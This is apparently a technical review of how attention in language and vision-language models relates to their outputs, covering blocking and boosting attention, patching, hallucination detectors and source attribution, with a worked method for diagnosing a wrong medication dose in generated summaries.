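In a long answer, attention to a given source may matter for only a few words. Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, tested this with a task that pairs a picture of a fruit with an unrelated maths puzzle. The model has to write "The fruit in the image is", name the fruit, and then answer the puzzle.

They blocked attention to the image in two ways. Lazy blocking affects only the position that is producing the next token. Image information can still reach that position indirectly, because other positions may have collected it in earlier layers. Total blocking prevents this by stopping every position after the image from attending to it. The table shows how often four models named the right fruit.

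| Blocking of the image | LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 64.9% | 64.8% | 65.3% |
| Lazy, at the fruit's name | 6.4% | 33.4% | 36.1% | 46.7% |
| Total, at the fruit's name | 31.1% | 15.0% | 37.3% | 28.5% |
| Total, at the introductory words | 69.1% | 70.9% | 65.5% | 69.5% |

Blocking the image at the introductory words did no harm, so the damage at the fruit's name doesn't come merely from disrupting the model. Even total blocking didn't reduce accuracy to zero, because LLaVA-OneVision 7B often guessed common fruits such as bananas, and the Qwen models sometimes corrected their answers a few words later. The smallest model did worse under lazy blocking than under total blocking because it more often denied that there was a fruit or named something from the puzzle.

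Blocking the instruction between the two answers was even more disruptive, reducing the share of LLaVA-OneVision 7B responses that attempted the puzzle from 83.9 to 0.2 per cent. Blocking the first token throughout the response did no harm, even though it received about 0.3 of the attention in one example. A large attention weight can thus be unnecessary, which fits the earlier evidence on attention sinks.

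Information moves between positions only through attention, so blocking all attention to the image is much like deleting the image for that step. The result shows that the model needed the image when it named the fruit, but not that a modest shift in attention would have changed the name.

Gupta and colleagues also increased attention. They multiplied the weights on chosen tokens by a factor β and rescaled all weights to sum to 1, which is equivalent to adding ln β to those tokens' scores. The models had to describe how two objects were arranged in an image and how they were arranged in a conflicting caption. The next table shows how often the models got both right.

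| Model | No boost | Image boosted throughout | Relevant source boosted at the relevant step |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 21.3% | 8.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 28.5% | 16.5% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 50.7% | 16.1% | 53.4% |

The successful version increased attention to the image just as the model began to state the arrangement in the image, and to the caption just as it began to state the arrangement in the caption. Increasing attention to the image by the same amount throughout the response made every model worse.

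Like Dangal and Shakya, Gupta and colleagues treated all layers and heads alike, so a uniform change can work. But Gupta and colleagues multiplied attention to the relevant source by about 11 to 13 at two chosen steps, while Dangal and Shakya applied their bias towards function words at every step and measured an increase of at most 24 per cent. We can therefore infer little from Dangal and Shakya's null results about what a strong, well-timed push towards the evidence would do.

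### Values that a model holds but doesn't report

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) studies a failure like the wrong dose, in which the model reports another value even though the right one is in the prompt. The prompts assign "apple" to one key and "banana" to another, add filler text, and ask for the value of the first key. In the main experiments, the filler repeats the wrong value 12 times.

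With 256 tokens of this filler, Qwen2.5-3B usually failed. Karim and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the right value from the model's final hidden state. When the model chose the wrong value, the probe recovered the right one 74 per cent of the time (chance was about 2 per cent), so the information had reached the last layer without determining the answer.

To find out where the failure arose, one study compared prompts that differed only in their filler. It copied a single layer's attention output from a run with random filler into a run with the repeated wrong value, and measured how much of the lost answer margin this restored. Copying the most effective layer's output restored 18 per cent in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B, 23 per cent in that of Llama-3.2-3B and 36 per cent in that of Gemma-2-2B.

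Attention therefore contributed to the failure. But the patches copied attention outputs, which combine attention weights and value vectors, so the "attention deficits" in the paper's title could still be deficits in the value vectors. Separating the two would take the kind of swap described in the section on value vectors.

Karim and colleagues also conclude that late feed-forward blocks corrupt the answer, because copying those blocks' outputs from the successful run often lowered the margin. In the last layer, for example, the margin fell by 20 per cent of the original loss in Qwen and by 19 per cent in Gemma. But this means that the block's output favored the right answer more in the failing run than in the successful one, so the difference between the two outputs can't explain the failure. A more likely explanation is self-repair, in which a block suppresses the right answer less when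 the signal for it is weaker.

The most effective remedy was to restate the right values every 128 tokens. With 1,024 tokens of filler, this raised Qwen2.5-3B from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. But restating the values adds new keys and values close to the question, so the improvement can't show that the original attention weights caused the errors. Karim and colleagues designed controls that restate something irrelevant or wrong, but they report results only for the correct restatement.

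### Null and positive results

An intervention can have no effect even when attention matters a lot, because the effects of different heads can cancel out. Suppose two heads each give 0.3 of their attention to "5". At a weight of 1, one would add 4 to the answer margin and the other would subtract 4. Raising both weights to 0.5 leaves the margin unchanged, though raising either one alone would move it by 0.8. Karim and colleagues found heads with opposite effects in Gemma. Disabling one raised the right answer's margin by 0.51, and disabling another lowered it by 0.32.

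Self-repair can also hide an effect, as can a second sentence that states the same dose. The change may shift the margin between candidate words without changing the word the model outputs. A null result therefore rules out a net effect of one particular change, in the places where the researcher made it and within the precision of the test, but doesn't show that attention has no effect on the output.

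A positive result can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose that the typing error leaves the head from the first table alone. In both runs it has its clean weights and values, so it adds 1.6 to the margin. The error instead makes a feed-forward block subtract 2, and the summary says 50 mg:

with error: 1.6 − 2 = −0.4

with error, old dose blocked: 0.625 · 4 − 2 = 0.5

Blocking attention to the old dose raises the weight on the current dose from 0.5 to 0.625 and corrects the summary. But attention was identical in the two runs, so a shift in attention cannot have caused the error, and the correction does not show what did.

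To test the natural shift, a researcher has to reproduce its actual direction and size by transplanting the attention weights from the clean run into the failing run. In this case the transplant would change nothing, correctly indicating that the shift did not matter. In the first table, the same transplant raises the head's contribution from −0.20 to 0.60, so the shift did matter there.

### Why a head attended where it did

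Even a successful transplant leaves open why the weights changed. Kamath and colleagues address this by describing the vector at each position as a sum of features, learned directions that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Since a score depends on the product of two such vectors, it splits into pairs:

score = Σ_i Σ_j (query feature i) · W · (key feature j) + remaining terms

W combines the head's query and key matrices, and the remaining terms cover constants and whatever the features don't capture. In the Aunt Sally example, part of the score came from a general search for names and part from a search for names of aunts and uncles.

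The researchers tested this account by weakening the feature that represents an aunt's or uncle's name at the token "Sally", but only in its contribution to the attention scores of selected heads. Claude 3.5 Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts. This required altering roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the heads. When the researchers froze the attention of all other heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that later heads normally compensate by attending where they otherwise wouldn't. If so, a test of a single head could easily have found no effect.

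In one experiment, the model had to say whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when the two didn't match. When the researchers replaced the feature for yellow with one for red on the query side, the first group attended less to "banana", the second group attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". This is strong evidence that attention can decide an answer, because the researchers changed a specific cause of the attention and both the attention and the answer changed as a result.

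Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, trace a weight back to the earlier components that produced it, without training a separate set of features. Their poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, puts the problem as finding the smallest set of components, and the smallest set of directions they write to, without which the head would not have attended to a token. To account for competition between tokens, they use relative attention:

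relative attention of a token = its score − the average score of the other tokens

In the three-token example from the start, the typing error raised the score of "50" from 1.0 to 2.5, while "5" stayed at 2.0 and the third token at 0. The relative attention of "50" rose from 0 to 1.5, and that of "5" fell from 1.5 to 0.75 even though its score didn't change.

The method then splits relative attention along the directions to which the head's combined query-key matrix responds most strongly, and attributes each part to earlier heads and feed-forward blocks. It needs only one run of the model and no patching. Removing the signals it identified also changed the models' performance on the tasks.

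Relative attention is a linear proxy for the softmax, and it can exaggerate the role of tokens that receive little attention. If the third token's score fell from 0 to −10, the relative attention of "50" would jump from 1.5 to 6.5, while its actual weight would rise only from 0.592 to 0.622. A component that caused this fall would look important even though it had barely changed the attention weight of "50".

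A later version, ACC++, avoids this by working with the actual attention weight. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) ranks the signals from earlier components by their effect on the weight and removes them one by one until the weight falls below a threshold. For the Mary and John task in Gemma-2 2B, this cut the average trace from 688 components and 7,086 connections to 87 components and 215 connections, so many of the connections found by the earlier version were probably spurious. An automated test could match a short description to 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 Small, but to only 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B.

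The traces also varied with the prompt. In GPT-2 Small, the mechanism for choosing between Mary and John depended on the order of the names, and in Pythia-160M it depended on smaller changes in wording. Explaining the wrong dose would therefore require tracing the clinician's own two prompts. Tracing the attention weight on "50" in both could show which earlier component raised its attention score after the typing error. Removing that component's signal from only that score would test whether the dose goes back to 5 mg.

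## How well attention changes predict errors and source use

Transplanting attention weights, or tracing them back to earlier components, takes extra work for every prompt. A hospital that wants to check thousands of summaries needs a method that takes less work. The model already computes attention weights, and they can serve as a warning sign as long as they predict errors, even if they don't cause them.

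Researchers usually score such predictions by AUC, the chance that a random error gets a higher warning score than a random correct passage. A method with an AUC of 0.70 can still miss most errors. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 summaries, 50 of which give a wrong dose, and the warning scores of right and wrong summaries follow bell curves of equal width. If the hospital accepts false alarms on 10 per cent of the correct summaries, it rechecks 95 of them unnecessarily and catches about 15 of the 50 errors. With an AUC of 0.90 and the same false alarm rate, it would catch about 35.

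### Statements that the source does not support

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, started from the idea that unsupported statements depend on how a model divides its attention between the source and its own output. For each head, they computed:

lookback ratio = a_source / (a_source + a_output)

Here a_source is the average weight on a context token, and a_output is the average weight on a token the model has already written. Averaging per token removes the simplest kind of dilution, because if all tokens have equal scores, the ratio stays at 0.5 for any length of text.

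Llama-2-7B-Chat has 1,024 heads, so each stretch of text gets 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues fitted a logistic regression on these ratios, with one coefficient per head, to predict whether the source supports the text. GPT-4o provided the labels by marking unsupported spans in 1,000 news summaries and in answers to 2,655 questions. They compared this detector with one that uses the model's hidden states, and the table gives the AUC of each on the training task and on the other task.

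| Detector | Questions | Questions to summaries | Summaries | Summaries to questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios, marked spans | 0.912 | 0.853 | 0.888 | 0.820 |
| Hidden states (layer 28), marked spans | 0.914 | 0.836 | 0.833 | 0.847 |
| Lookback ratios, 8-token windows | 0.871 | 0.661 | 0.853 | 0.660 |
| Hidden states (layer 28), 8-token windows | 0.973 | 0.577 | 0.952 | 0.588 |

The first two rows overstate practical performance because they depend on someone having already marked where each error begins and ends. With fixed windows, the lookback detector's score dropped to 0.66 on the other task. The hidden-state detector did better on its own task but worse on the other one.

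The coefficients were positive for some heads, where more attention to the source went with correct text, and negative for others, where more attention to the model's own output did. A detector using the 100 heads with the largest coefficients of either sign reached 0.828 when moved from questions to summaries. Using only the 100 most positive heads gave 0.754, and using only the 100 most negative gave 0.744. Averaging all heads into one number would therefore lose much of the signal.

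Chuang and colleagues also used the detector to choose among eight possible continuations at a time, keeping the one it rated best. This raised the share of correct summaries on XSum from 49.0 to 58.6 per cent. The procedure selects among texts the model has already generated and does not change the attention weights, so it cannot show whether attention caused the errors. Selecting with a text classifier that had no access to attention gave 59.0 per cent, although the classifier had far more training data.

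### From one dataset to another

In AggTruth, Matys and colleagues dropped the comparison with the model's own output and looked only at attention to the source passage. They tried four features for each head:

- the total attention on the passage
- the entropy of that attention
- the similarity between the head's weights and those of other heads in its layer
- the Jensen-Shannon distance between the head's weights and the layer's average

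They also retrained Lookback Lens on their own prompts. They trained each detector on one dataset, then tested it on a second dataset from the same task and two datasets from the other task. The results below are for Llama-2 with 8-token windows.

| Feature and training task | Validation | New dataset, same task | Other task, two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios, questions | 0.833 | 0.752 | 0.643 and 0.681 |
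| Total attention on passage, questions | 0.799 | 0.723 | 0.670 and 0.710 |
| Lookback ratios, summaries | 0.882 | 0.700 | 0.523 and 0.521 |
| Total attention on passage, summaries | 0.885 | 0.706 | 0.724 and 0.660 |

Even switching to another dataset for the same task lowered scores by 0.08 to 0.18. When trained on summaries and tested on questions, Lookback Lens was close to chance. Matys and colleagues suspect that including the instructions and the question in its ratio hurts its performance, since these change from task to task.

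Matys and colleagues also tested five ways of selecting heads. Keeping about half the heads or more usually worked best, but much smaller sets sometimes did well. In Gemma-2, a detector trained on summaries scored 0.749 and 0.625 on the two question datasets with a tenth of the heads, compared with 0.697 and 0.572 with all of them. However, they report the selection method that did best on the test sets, which inflates the results. Without selection, total attention in Llama-2 scored 0.582 and 0.697 when transferred from questions to summaries, no clear improvement on Lookback Lens. It still outperformed Lookback Lens when transferred from summaries to questions, scoring 0.722 and 0.660.

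*Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) reports a similar benefit from selecting attention heads. About 100 heads worked as well as more than 1,000 on familiar recordings and better on unfamiliar ones. But detectors trained on transcription did not generalize to speech translation.

Even a detector that ranks passages well can give misleading probabilities. Matys and colleagues gave errors and correct passages equal total weight in training, so a score of 0.8 means at best an 80 per cent chance of error when half of all passages contain one. If only 5 per cent do, the odds of error are 19 times lower, and the same score means a 17 per cent chance. The hospital would have to check a sample of its own summaries before treating the score as a probability.

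Neither detector would notice attention moving from one dose sentence to the other, because both treat the report as one block, as AgenticSum does.

### New models and cheaper predictors

A coefficient learned for an attention head in one model is meaningless for the head in the same position in another, because the two heads can behave differently. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) computed lookback ratios for the same unsupported token in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. The correlation between heads in matching positions was 0.04.

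To apply a detector trained on the smaller Llama-2 to the 13-billion-parameter version, Chuang and colleagues fitted a regression that reconstructs the smaller model's attention ratios from the larger model's. On questions with marked spans, the transferred detector reached an AUC of 0.806, compared with 0.933 for one trained directly on the larger model. Both models belong to the same family, so this result doesn't test transfer between families.

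LEMON is a neural network whose output doesn't depend on the order of the heads within a layer. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained it on five models and tested it on a sixth, using each of the six as the test model in turn. The table shows the average AUC over three tasks.

| Detector | AUC on unseen models |
|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.514 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.515 |
| Lookback Lens with matched heads | 0.571 |
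| Probability of each output token | 0.598 |
| LEMON with probabilities only | 0.645 |
| LEMON with attention only | 0.656 |
| LEMON with both | 0.694 |

The probability that a model gave to its own token performed better than Lookback Lens on unseen models, and using it requires neither training nor access to attention. In the three-token dose example, the model gave "50" a probability of only 53 per cent, which would be some warning by itself.

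The increase from 0.645 to 0.694 is the fairest measure of what attention adds here, since both figures come from trained networks. The larger gap between LEMON and the raw probabilities also includes the benefit of training. In a further test on ten other combinations of models and datasets, LEMON averaged 0.677 and raw probabilities 0.538. That gap also includes the benefit of training, and Bar-Shalom and colleagues give no result for a network trained on probabilities alone. Extracting the attention weights and running LEMON added 6 to 8 per cent to the time for each token.

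The answer word alone can also predict errors. If most of a model's errors on yes-or-no questions are a false "yes", a detector can do well by recognising "yes". *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, includes a baseline that uses only the identity of the answer token to check for this. The paper's detector, which records how each head divides attention among the sources, did best in 21 of 24 combinations of models and benchmarks.

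### Predicting what happens without a source

A detector of errors can't tell the clinician which sentence the dose came from. The method AT2, which Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, introduced, addresses that question. It defines a source's influence as the effect of removing it, and learns to predict this effect from attention:

1. The model answers a request, and the researchers keep its answer fixed.
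2. They remove each source with a probability of one half by blocking all attention to it, and record how probable the fixed answer is now. They repeat this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples.
3. From the undisturbed run, they take each head's attention mass on each source, averaged over the answer's tokens. This is the quantity C_uv from the segment measure.
4. They give head h a coefficient θ_h and score source s by a weighted sum, where C_h(s) is the attention mass from step 3:

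   score(s) = Σ_h θ_h · C_h(s)

5. They add up the scores of the sources left in place after each removal, and adjust the coefficients until these sums correlate as closely as possible with the log-odds of the answer.

Suppose that one head gives 0.3 of its attention to the sentence with 5 mg and 0.1 to the sentence with 50 mg, while a second head gives them 0.1 and 0.7. Averaging the heads ranks the 50 mg sentence first, by 0.4 to 0.2. If training has given the first head a coefficient of 4 and the second a coefficient of 0.5, the scores are:

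5 mg sentence: 4 · 0.3 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 1.25

50 mg sentence: 4 · 0.1 + 0.5 · 0.7 = 0.75

The order reverses because, in the training examples, the second head's attention said little about what the model needed.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared AT2's scores with the effects of actually removing sources, using 400 new examples from each dataset. One test removed the five highest-scoring sources and measured how far the answer's log-probability fell. Another removed sources at random and computed the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects. AT2 consistently beat both gradients and the plain average of all heads, which was especially poor for Phi-3.5-mini. AT2 did about as well as methods that make at least 32 removals for every new example, and it took less than half the time of a single run.

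AT2's coefficients transferred to new tasks much better than the error detectors did. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. This may be partly because AT2 always predicts the same thing, the effect of a removal in the model it was trained on, whereas unsupported statements can arise in different ways in summaries and answers.

The removals calibrate attention in a limited sense. Step 5 rewards correlation, which stays the same if all scores double, so a score of 1.25 ranks a sentence but doesn't predict how far the answer's probability would fall without it. Predicting the size of that drop would require fitting a scale to further removals.

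Random removals also handle duplicate evidence better than deleting one sentence at a time. In the earlier example with 5 mg in both the drug list and the treatment plan, deleting the plan sentence lowered the answer margin by 0.011 with the list in place and by 0.500 without it. Random removals include both situations, so its average effect is:

(0.011 + 0.500) / 2 ≈ 0.256

The same calculation for the list sentence gives 0.645, about 2.5 times as much. But the head in that example gave the list 8 times as much attention as the plan. If AT2 had only this head, it would understate the plan's effect relative to the list's, whatever coefficient it learned.

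The causal evidence in AT2 comes entirely from removing sentences, which shows that the answer depends on a sentence being available. The coefficients let AT2 predict that dependence from attention with little compute. Neither shows that the attention weights themselves produced the answer, because nobody changed a weight while leaving the sentence available. A sentence can also influence the answer and still be wrong. If the summary gives 50 mg, AT2 could correctly rank the 50 mg sentence first without indicating that the dose is out of date.

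### Where attention predicted little

The clearest mismatch between attention and behaviour comes from *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*. Qwen3.5-4B had to complete 50 tasks with a command tool that always failed. After repeated attempts, it received one of five messages or none. The reassuring messages said that the failure was not its fault and that it could stop. The table compares the average attention on each message with how often the model gave up.

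| Message | Attention on the message | Gave up |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8% |
| Technical, impersonal | 0.250 | 8% |
| Technical, first person | 0.295 | 12% |
| Reassuring, first person | 0.427 | 36% |
| Reassuring, impersonal | 0.466 | 14% |
| Reassuring, first person, words shuffled | 0.548 | 8% |

The shuffled message contained the same words as the effective one and drew more attention, but the model gave up no more often than it did with no message. Across the five messages, the rank correlation between attention and giving up is only about 0.1. The study attributes the messages' ranking by attention to how surprising their wording was. A strange sentence in a patient's report might likewise attract attention without affecting the dose.

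The study concludes that high attention is neither necessary nor sufficient for an effect. The shuffled message supports the claim that it isn't sufficient. The evidence that it isn't necessary is weaker, since the only message with a clear effect still received 0.427 of the attention. The comparison also uses averages for groups of runs, so it doesn't test whether, among runs with the same message, the model gave up more often when it attended to the message more.

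In *G-IdiomAlign* (2026), Ye, Sun and colleagues compared individual outputs and described attention only as a "correlational diagnostic signal". They asked Qwen3-8B for an idiom's equivalent in another language, with or without an English definition. Two people labelled 200 outputs for each condition, of which 189 were usable. With the definition, 123 of the 189 were correct, compared with 53 without it.

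Attention to the definition was slightly higher for correct outputs (median 0.07) than for wrong ones (0.06). The Cliff's delta was 0.24, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.62. Attention to the idiom did not separate right from wrong outputs, and without a definition none of the attention measures did so reliably. These results come from one model, and Ye and colleagues did not test whether attention predicts correctness on new outputs. Definition length could also contribute to the difference, because longer definitions tend to receive more total attention and may be more helpful. The jump in correct answers when the researchers added definitions is better evidence that definitions help.

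A third negative result concerns correcting errors. *The Evidence Anchoring Boundary* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 300 examples for each of four models that answer questions about images. It compared attention to an object when a model correctly reported it and when it missed it, and measured attention to other objects when the model reported one that wasn't there. The attention maps showed where the models attended but gave no stable rule for correcting answers across models and types of error, so the paper's correction method doesn't use attention.

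All three studies used aggregate attention, which could hide a useful signal, and two of them explicitly averaged over heads. In the idiom study, the most prominent heads with and without a definition overlapped by only 0.32, while the most prominent layers overlapped by 0.90. AT2 provides the strongest evidence that averaging matters because it compares averaged and weighted heads on the same examples. But keeping heads separate is not enough by itself. Lookback Lens has a coefficient for every head and was still near chance on unseen models because its coefficients no longer matched the heads.

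Zhou and colleagues also show how to test whether a signal adds information beyond a model's confidence. Their signal was the change in the model's preference for "yes" when they removed the visual information. Among "yes" answers given with the same confidence, this signal distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUC of only 0.514 to 0.526 on one benchmark.

None of the attention detectors in this section has passed the equivalent test for the clinician's problem. They use attention from a single run, not the change between a clean and an altered prompt, so we can't infer from their AUCs how well r_u would predict a wrong dose. To find out, researchers would have to compare right and wrong summaries in which the model gave the dose with equal confidence, and check whether r_u was higher in the wrong ones.

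## How to use attention change as a diagnostic, step by step

The eight steps below show how to investigate the wrong dose, starting from one odd summary. They begin with measurements, move on to interventions, and should end with a claim the evidence supports. All figures for the dose are illustrative.

### 1. Fix the question before looking

The researcher wants to know whether the typing error led the model to output 50 mg by moving attention from the sentence with 5 mg to the sentence with 50 mg. Before opening an attention map, the researcher writes down the segments (those two sentences and everything else), the output position to examine, and the layers and heads. Li and colleagues also fix their segments in advance, splitting the text at punctuation. They suggest that a fuller version could make each numerical claim its own segment and give it extra weight, which would suit a dose.

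Fixing these choices guards against patterns that appear only because someone searched for them. Suppose that 7 per cent of harmless typing errors shift any given head by 0.030 nats or more. In a model with 1,000 heads, a harmless error will then shift about 70 heads that far, and one of them may well seem to explain the dose. Gandikota, Sharma and colleagues (*How VLMs Plan What's Next*, 2026) avoided this problem by splitting their data. They used 200 pairs of runs to rank all 1,152 heads of a model that reads images and text, another 100 pairs to decide how many heads to keep, and another 500 for the results they reported.

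### 2. Measure the shift under teacher forcing

The researcher adds the same words, "The current dose is", after both prompts and records the attention at "is". The weights go from (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) in the clean run to (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) in the run with the typing error, so r_u is 0.030 nats. Both runs contain the same output text, so the shift can't come from differences in the wording of the two summaries.

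Recording attention weights may require changes to the model's code, which can introduce errors. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a study that swaps the names of answer options, reports two useful checks. The model chose the same answers with the modified code as with the original on all 48 test items, and every head's attention weights summed to 1.

### 3. Compare it with harmless typing errors

A value of 0.030 means little by itself. The researcher needs a comparison set, say 200 similar typing errors in the same request that leave the summary unchanged. If 14 of them shift the chosen head's attention by at least 0.030, the original shift is larger than 93 per cent of harmless ones. If 80 do, a shift of that size is ordinary. Without this comparison, the researcher could mistake the normal effect of any typing error for a sign of this particular failure.

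An unusually large shift can still be helpful. *SpikCTU* (2026) describes a speech recogniser that revises its answer in several steps. The divergence between its attention at neighbouring steps averaged 0.0234 in runs that stayed correct, 0.0259 in runs that corrected a mistake, and 0.0260 in runs that got worse. In the dose example, the researcher therefore also records which sentence gained attention and which lost it.

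### 4. Check whether the shift came before the wrong word

A shift at "is" precedes the dose, but the researcher supplied the words before it, and the model's own summaries may have diverged earlier.

The researcher therefore repeats the measurement on the summaries as the model wrote them, at the last position before they differ. If the head's attention doesn't shift there but shifts a lot after "50", the shift followed the error and can't have caused it.

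### 5. Measure value drift beside it

An attention map doesn't show whether the values changed too, so a researcher who relied on the map would attribute the head's entire loss to attention. In the dose example, attention's calculated share of the loss is only 67 or 44 per cent, depending on how one counts the interaction between weights and values.

The researcher can skip this step for the report's tokens if the model is decoder-only and the request comes after the report.

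### 6. Replace the suspected sentence

Attention to a sentence doesn't prove that the model took the dose from it. To test whether it did, the researcher replaces the sentence containing 50 mg with one of the same length that contains no dose, and has the model write the summary again. Deleting the sentence instead would shorten the report and move every later token. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem in their driving experiments by replacing the camera image with a black frame and the model's written reasoning with an equal number of padding tokens.

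If the summary now gives 5 mg, the wrong dose depended on the sentence. If it still gives 50 mg, the number probably came from elsewhere, such as a second mention in the report or a learned tendency to give the usual dose. Changing 50 mg to 70 mg is a better test, because if the summary then gives 70 mg, the number almost certainly came from that sentence.

Replacing a different sentence of the same length serves as a control. In *SpikCTU*, masking the tenth of the recording that received the most attention lowered accuracy from 81.7 to 64.1 per cent. Masking random parts of the same size lowered it to 77.2 per cent, so about a quarter of the drop would have occurred without using attention to choose the parts.

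### 7. Restore the weights, the values and both

Replacing a sentence shows that the model needed it, but not that the shift in attention mattered. To test the shift, the researcher reruns the failing prompt with the head's clean weights, then with its clean values, then with both. *Deneb-Vritra* uses a common measure of how much a patch repairs:

restored share = (patched margin − failing margin) / (clean margin − failing margin)

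In the dose example, restoring the clean weights raises the margin from −0.2 to 0.6. The clean margin is 1.6, so this recovers 44 per cent of the loss. Restoring the clean values recovers 33 per cent, and restoring both recovers all of it. Testing only one repair could make the other factor look irrelevant.

A repair can also succeed because almost any disturbance would have changed the wrong answer. The matched control tests for this by moving the same amount of attention between two irrelevant sentences, such as one about allergies and one about diet. *Attention at Rest Stays at Rest* (2026), which studies errors in image descriptions, compares several such disturbances, including random noise and earlier attention weights shuffled to other parts of the image. The paper notes that each disturbance has its own strength, so anyone borrowing the design should also match the size of the change.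 For interventions on value vectors, *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) offers a control that replaces the heavily attended token's value vector with an ordinary one from another run and leaves the attention weights unchanged.

Copying a run's internal states into the same run should change nothing. When Guo and colleagues did this on six models, accuracy stayed the same in four and fell by one answer out of 57 in the other two. An effect of that size in the real experiment would be noise.

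Gandikota and colleagues chose their pairs of runs so that the model's answer would show what a patch had copied. The model was shown a strip of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and had to name the letter inside a given shape. Copying the location of the right panel would produce a different letter from copying the finished answer. In the dose example, the clean weights could come from a report with a current dose of 7 mg and an old dose of 70 mg. If the summary then gave 5 mg, that would show that the patch had redirected the head, while 7 mg would show that it had copied the answer.

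In their experiment, patching the outputs of 16 heads produced the letter at the copied location in 85.9 per cent of cases, compared with at most 0.1 per cent for random heads from the same layers. Patching the queries and keys that determine the attention weights of the most important heads did so in 95.0 per cent. When the 16 heads instead received the other image's values, the answer stayed the same in 95.4 per cent. Jiang and colleagues found that values mattered more than weights in models with conflicting sources, so neither result would establish which matters more for a dose.

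A researcher can also run the test in reverse by copying the model's whole internal state while holding the attention weights fixed. In *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), this patch kept 90 per cent of its effect, so most of the effect didn't depend on changes in the attention weights.

### 8. Repeat it on new examples

A head that looked important in one case will often look less important in the next, because luck contributed to its selection. Testing the head on new examples guards against generalising from a lucky case. These examples should include harmless typing errors as well as errors that change the dose.

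Suppose 1,000 new typing errors produce 50 wrong doses. The head's attention shifts by at least 0.030 in 30 of the wrong summaries and in 67 of the 950 correct ones. Of these 97 large shifts, 31 per cent occur with a wrong dose, which would justify checking the summary again but not correcting it automatically.

For its patching experiments, *How LLMs Are Persuaded* kept only questions where a persuasive passage had changed a right answer to the intended wrong one. That is a sensible way to study how such errors arise, but those examples alone can't show how often the same internal change occurs when the model still answers correctly.

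### Without access to the model's internals

A clinician who can only send prompts and read answers can still do the steps that need only text, such as collecting harmless typing errors, finding the first word where two summaries differ, replacing sentences and repeating the test on new reports. If the service samples its answers, the clinician has to run each prompt many times. The clinician can follow the answer margin as well as the printed dose if the service returns token probabilities.

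Measuring attention or value drift and restoring either one requires access to the model's internals. Without that access, the clinician can conclude only that the wrong dose depended on a particular sentence. The clinician could study a model with public weights instead, but the findings would apply only to that model.

### What each result permits

The table gives the strongest sentence that each pattern of results supports for the dose.

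| Result | Strongest permitted sentence |
|---|---|
| r_u is 0.030 under teacher forcing, with no other test | Attention moved from the sentence with 5 mg to the sentence with 50 mg. |
| The shift is also larger than 93% of harmless ones | Attention moved more than it does after most harmless typing errors. |
| The shift appears only after "50" | Attention moved after the model had written the wrong dose. |
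| On new examples, large shifts accompany wrong doses more often than correct ones | A large shift is a warning sign of a wrong dose. |
| Replacing the 50 mg sentence corrects the dose, and replacing another sentence does not | The wrong dose depended on the sentence with 50 mg. |
| Restoring the clean weights leaves the margin unchanged | Restoring these weights had no measurable net effect. |
| Restoring the clean weights raises the margin from −0.2 to 0.6, and the matched control has almost no effect | Restoring the weights recovered 44% of the lost margin. |
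| Clean values alone recover 33%, and both together recover 100% | The changes in weights and values together account for the lost margin, and repairing either corrects the dose. |
| The restoration results hold on new examples | In this model, attention shifts contribute to wrong doses after typing errors of this kind. |

### A study that switched its mechanism off

*Concept-Grounded Attention* (2026) shows that an attention measurement can mislead without a comparison. Duggal, Ramanna and Vassiliades built a graph of the concepts in a set of passages, such as names and noun phrases, and linked related ones. They used the graph to add a bias to the attention scores in two layers of flan-t5-small, a small encoder-decoder model. They hoped this would steer attention towards concepts from the evidence for the right answer and away from distractors.

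The model favoured the evidence even without the graph. With the bias on, pairs of words linked to the evidence received on average 2.758 times as much attention as other linked pairs, and the ratio was above 1 for all 197 test questions that contained both types. When Duggal and colleagues disabled the bias and kept the passages and everything else the same, the ratio was 2.759. This was partly because words linked to the evidence tend to be close together. Leaving out pairs within the same concept and matching the rest for distance lowered the ratio to 2.03.

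The bias averaged 0.0020, while the attention scores had a standard deviation of 4.30. The paper describes the gap as about four orders of magnitude, although these figures put it nearer three. In a typical question, the bias changed the vocabulary scores by at most 0.006, while the chosen token's smallest lead over the next-highest-scoring token was typically 0.93. All 200 answers stayed the same.

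They also multiplied the bias to see whether a stronger version would help.

| Bias multiplied by | Attention ratio | Answers changed, of 200 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (disabled) | 2.759 | – | 0.188 |
| 1 | 2.758 | 0 | 0.188 |
| 10 | 2.748 | 2 | 0.188 |
| 100 | 2.648 | 9 | 0.190 |
| 1,000 | 2.257 | 122 | 0.157 |
| 10,000 | 2.445 | 136 | 0.111 |

Large multiples of the trained bias changed many answers, which shows that the output test could detect an effect and makes the null result for the trained bias itself more convincing. The stronger bias didn't direct attention to the evidence, and it eventually made the answers worse, though only the last drop in F1 was statistically significant.

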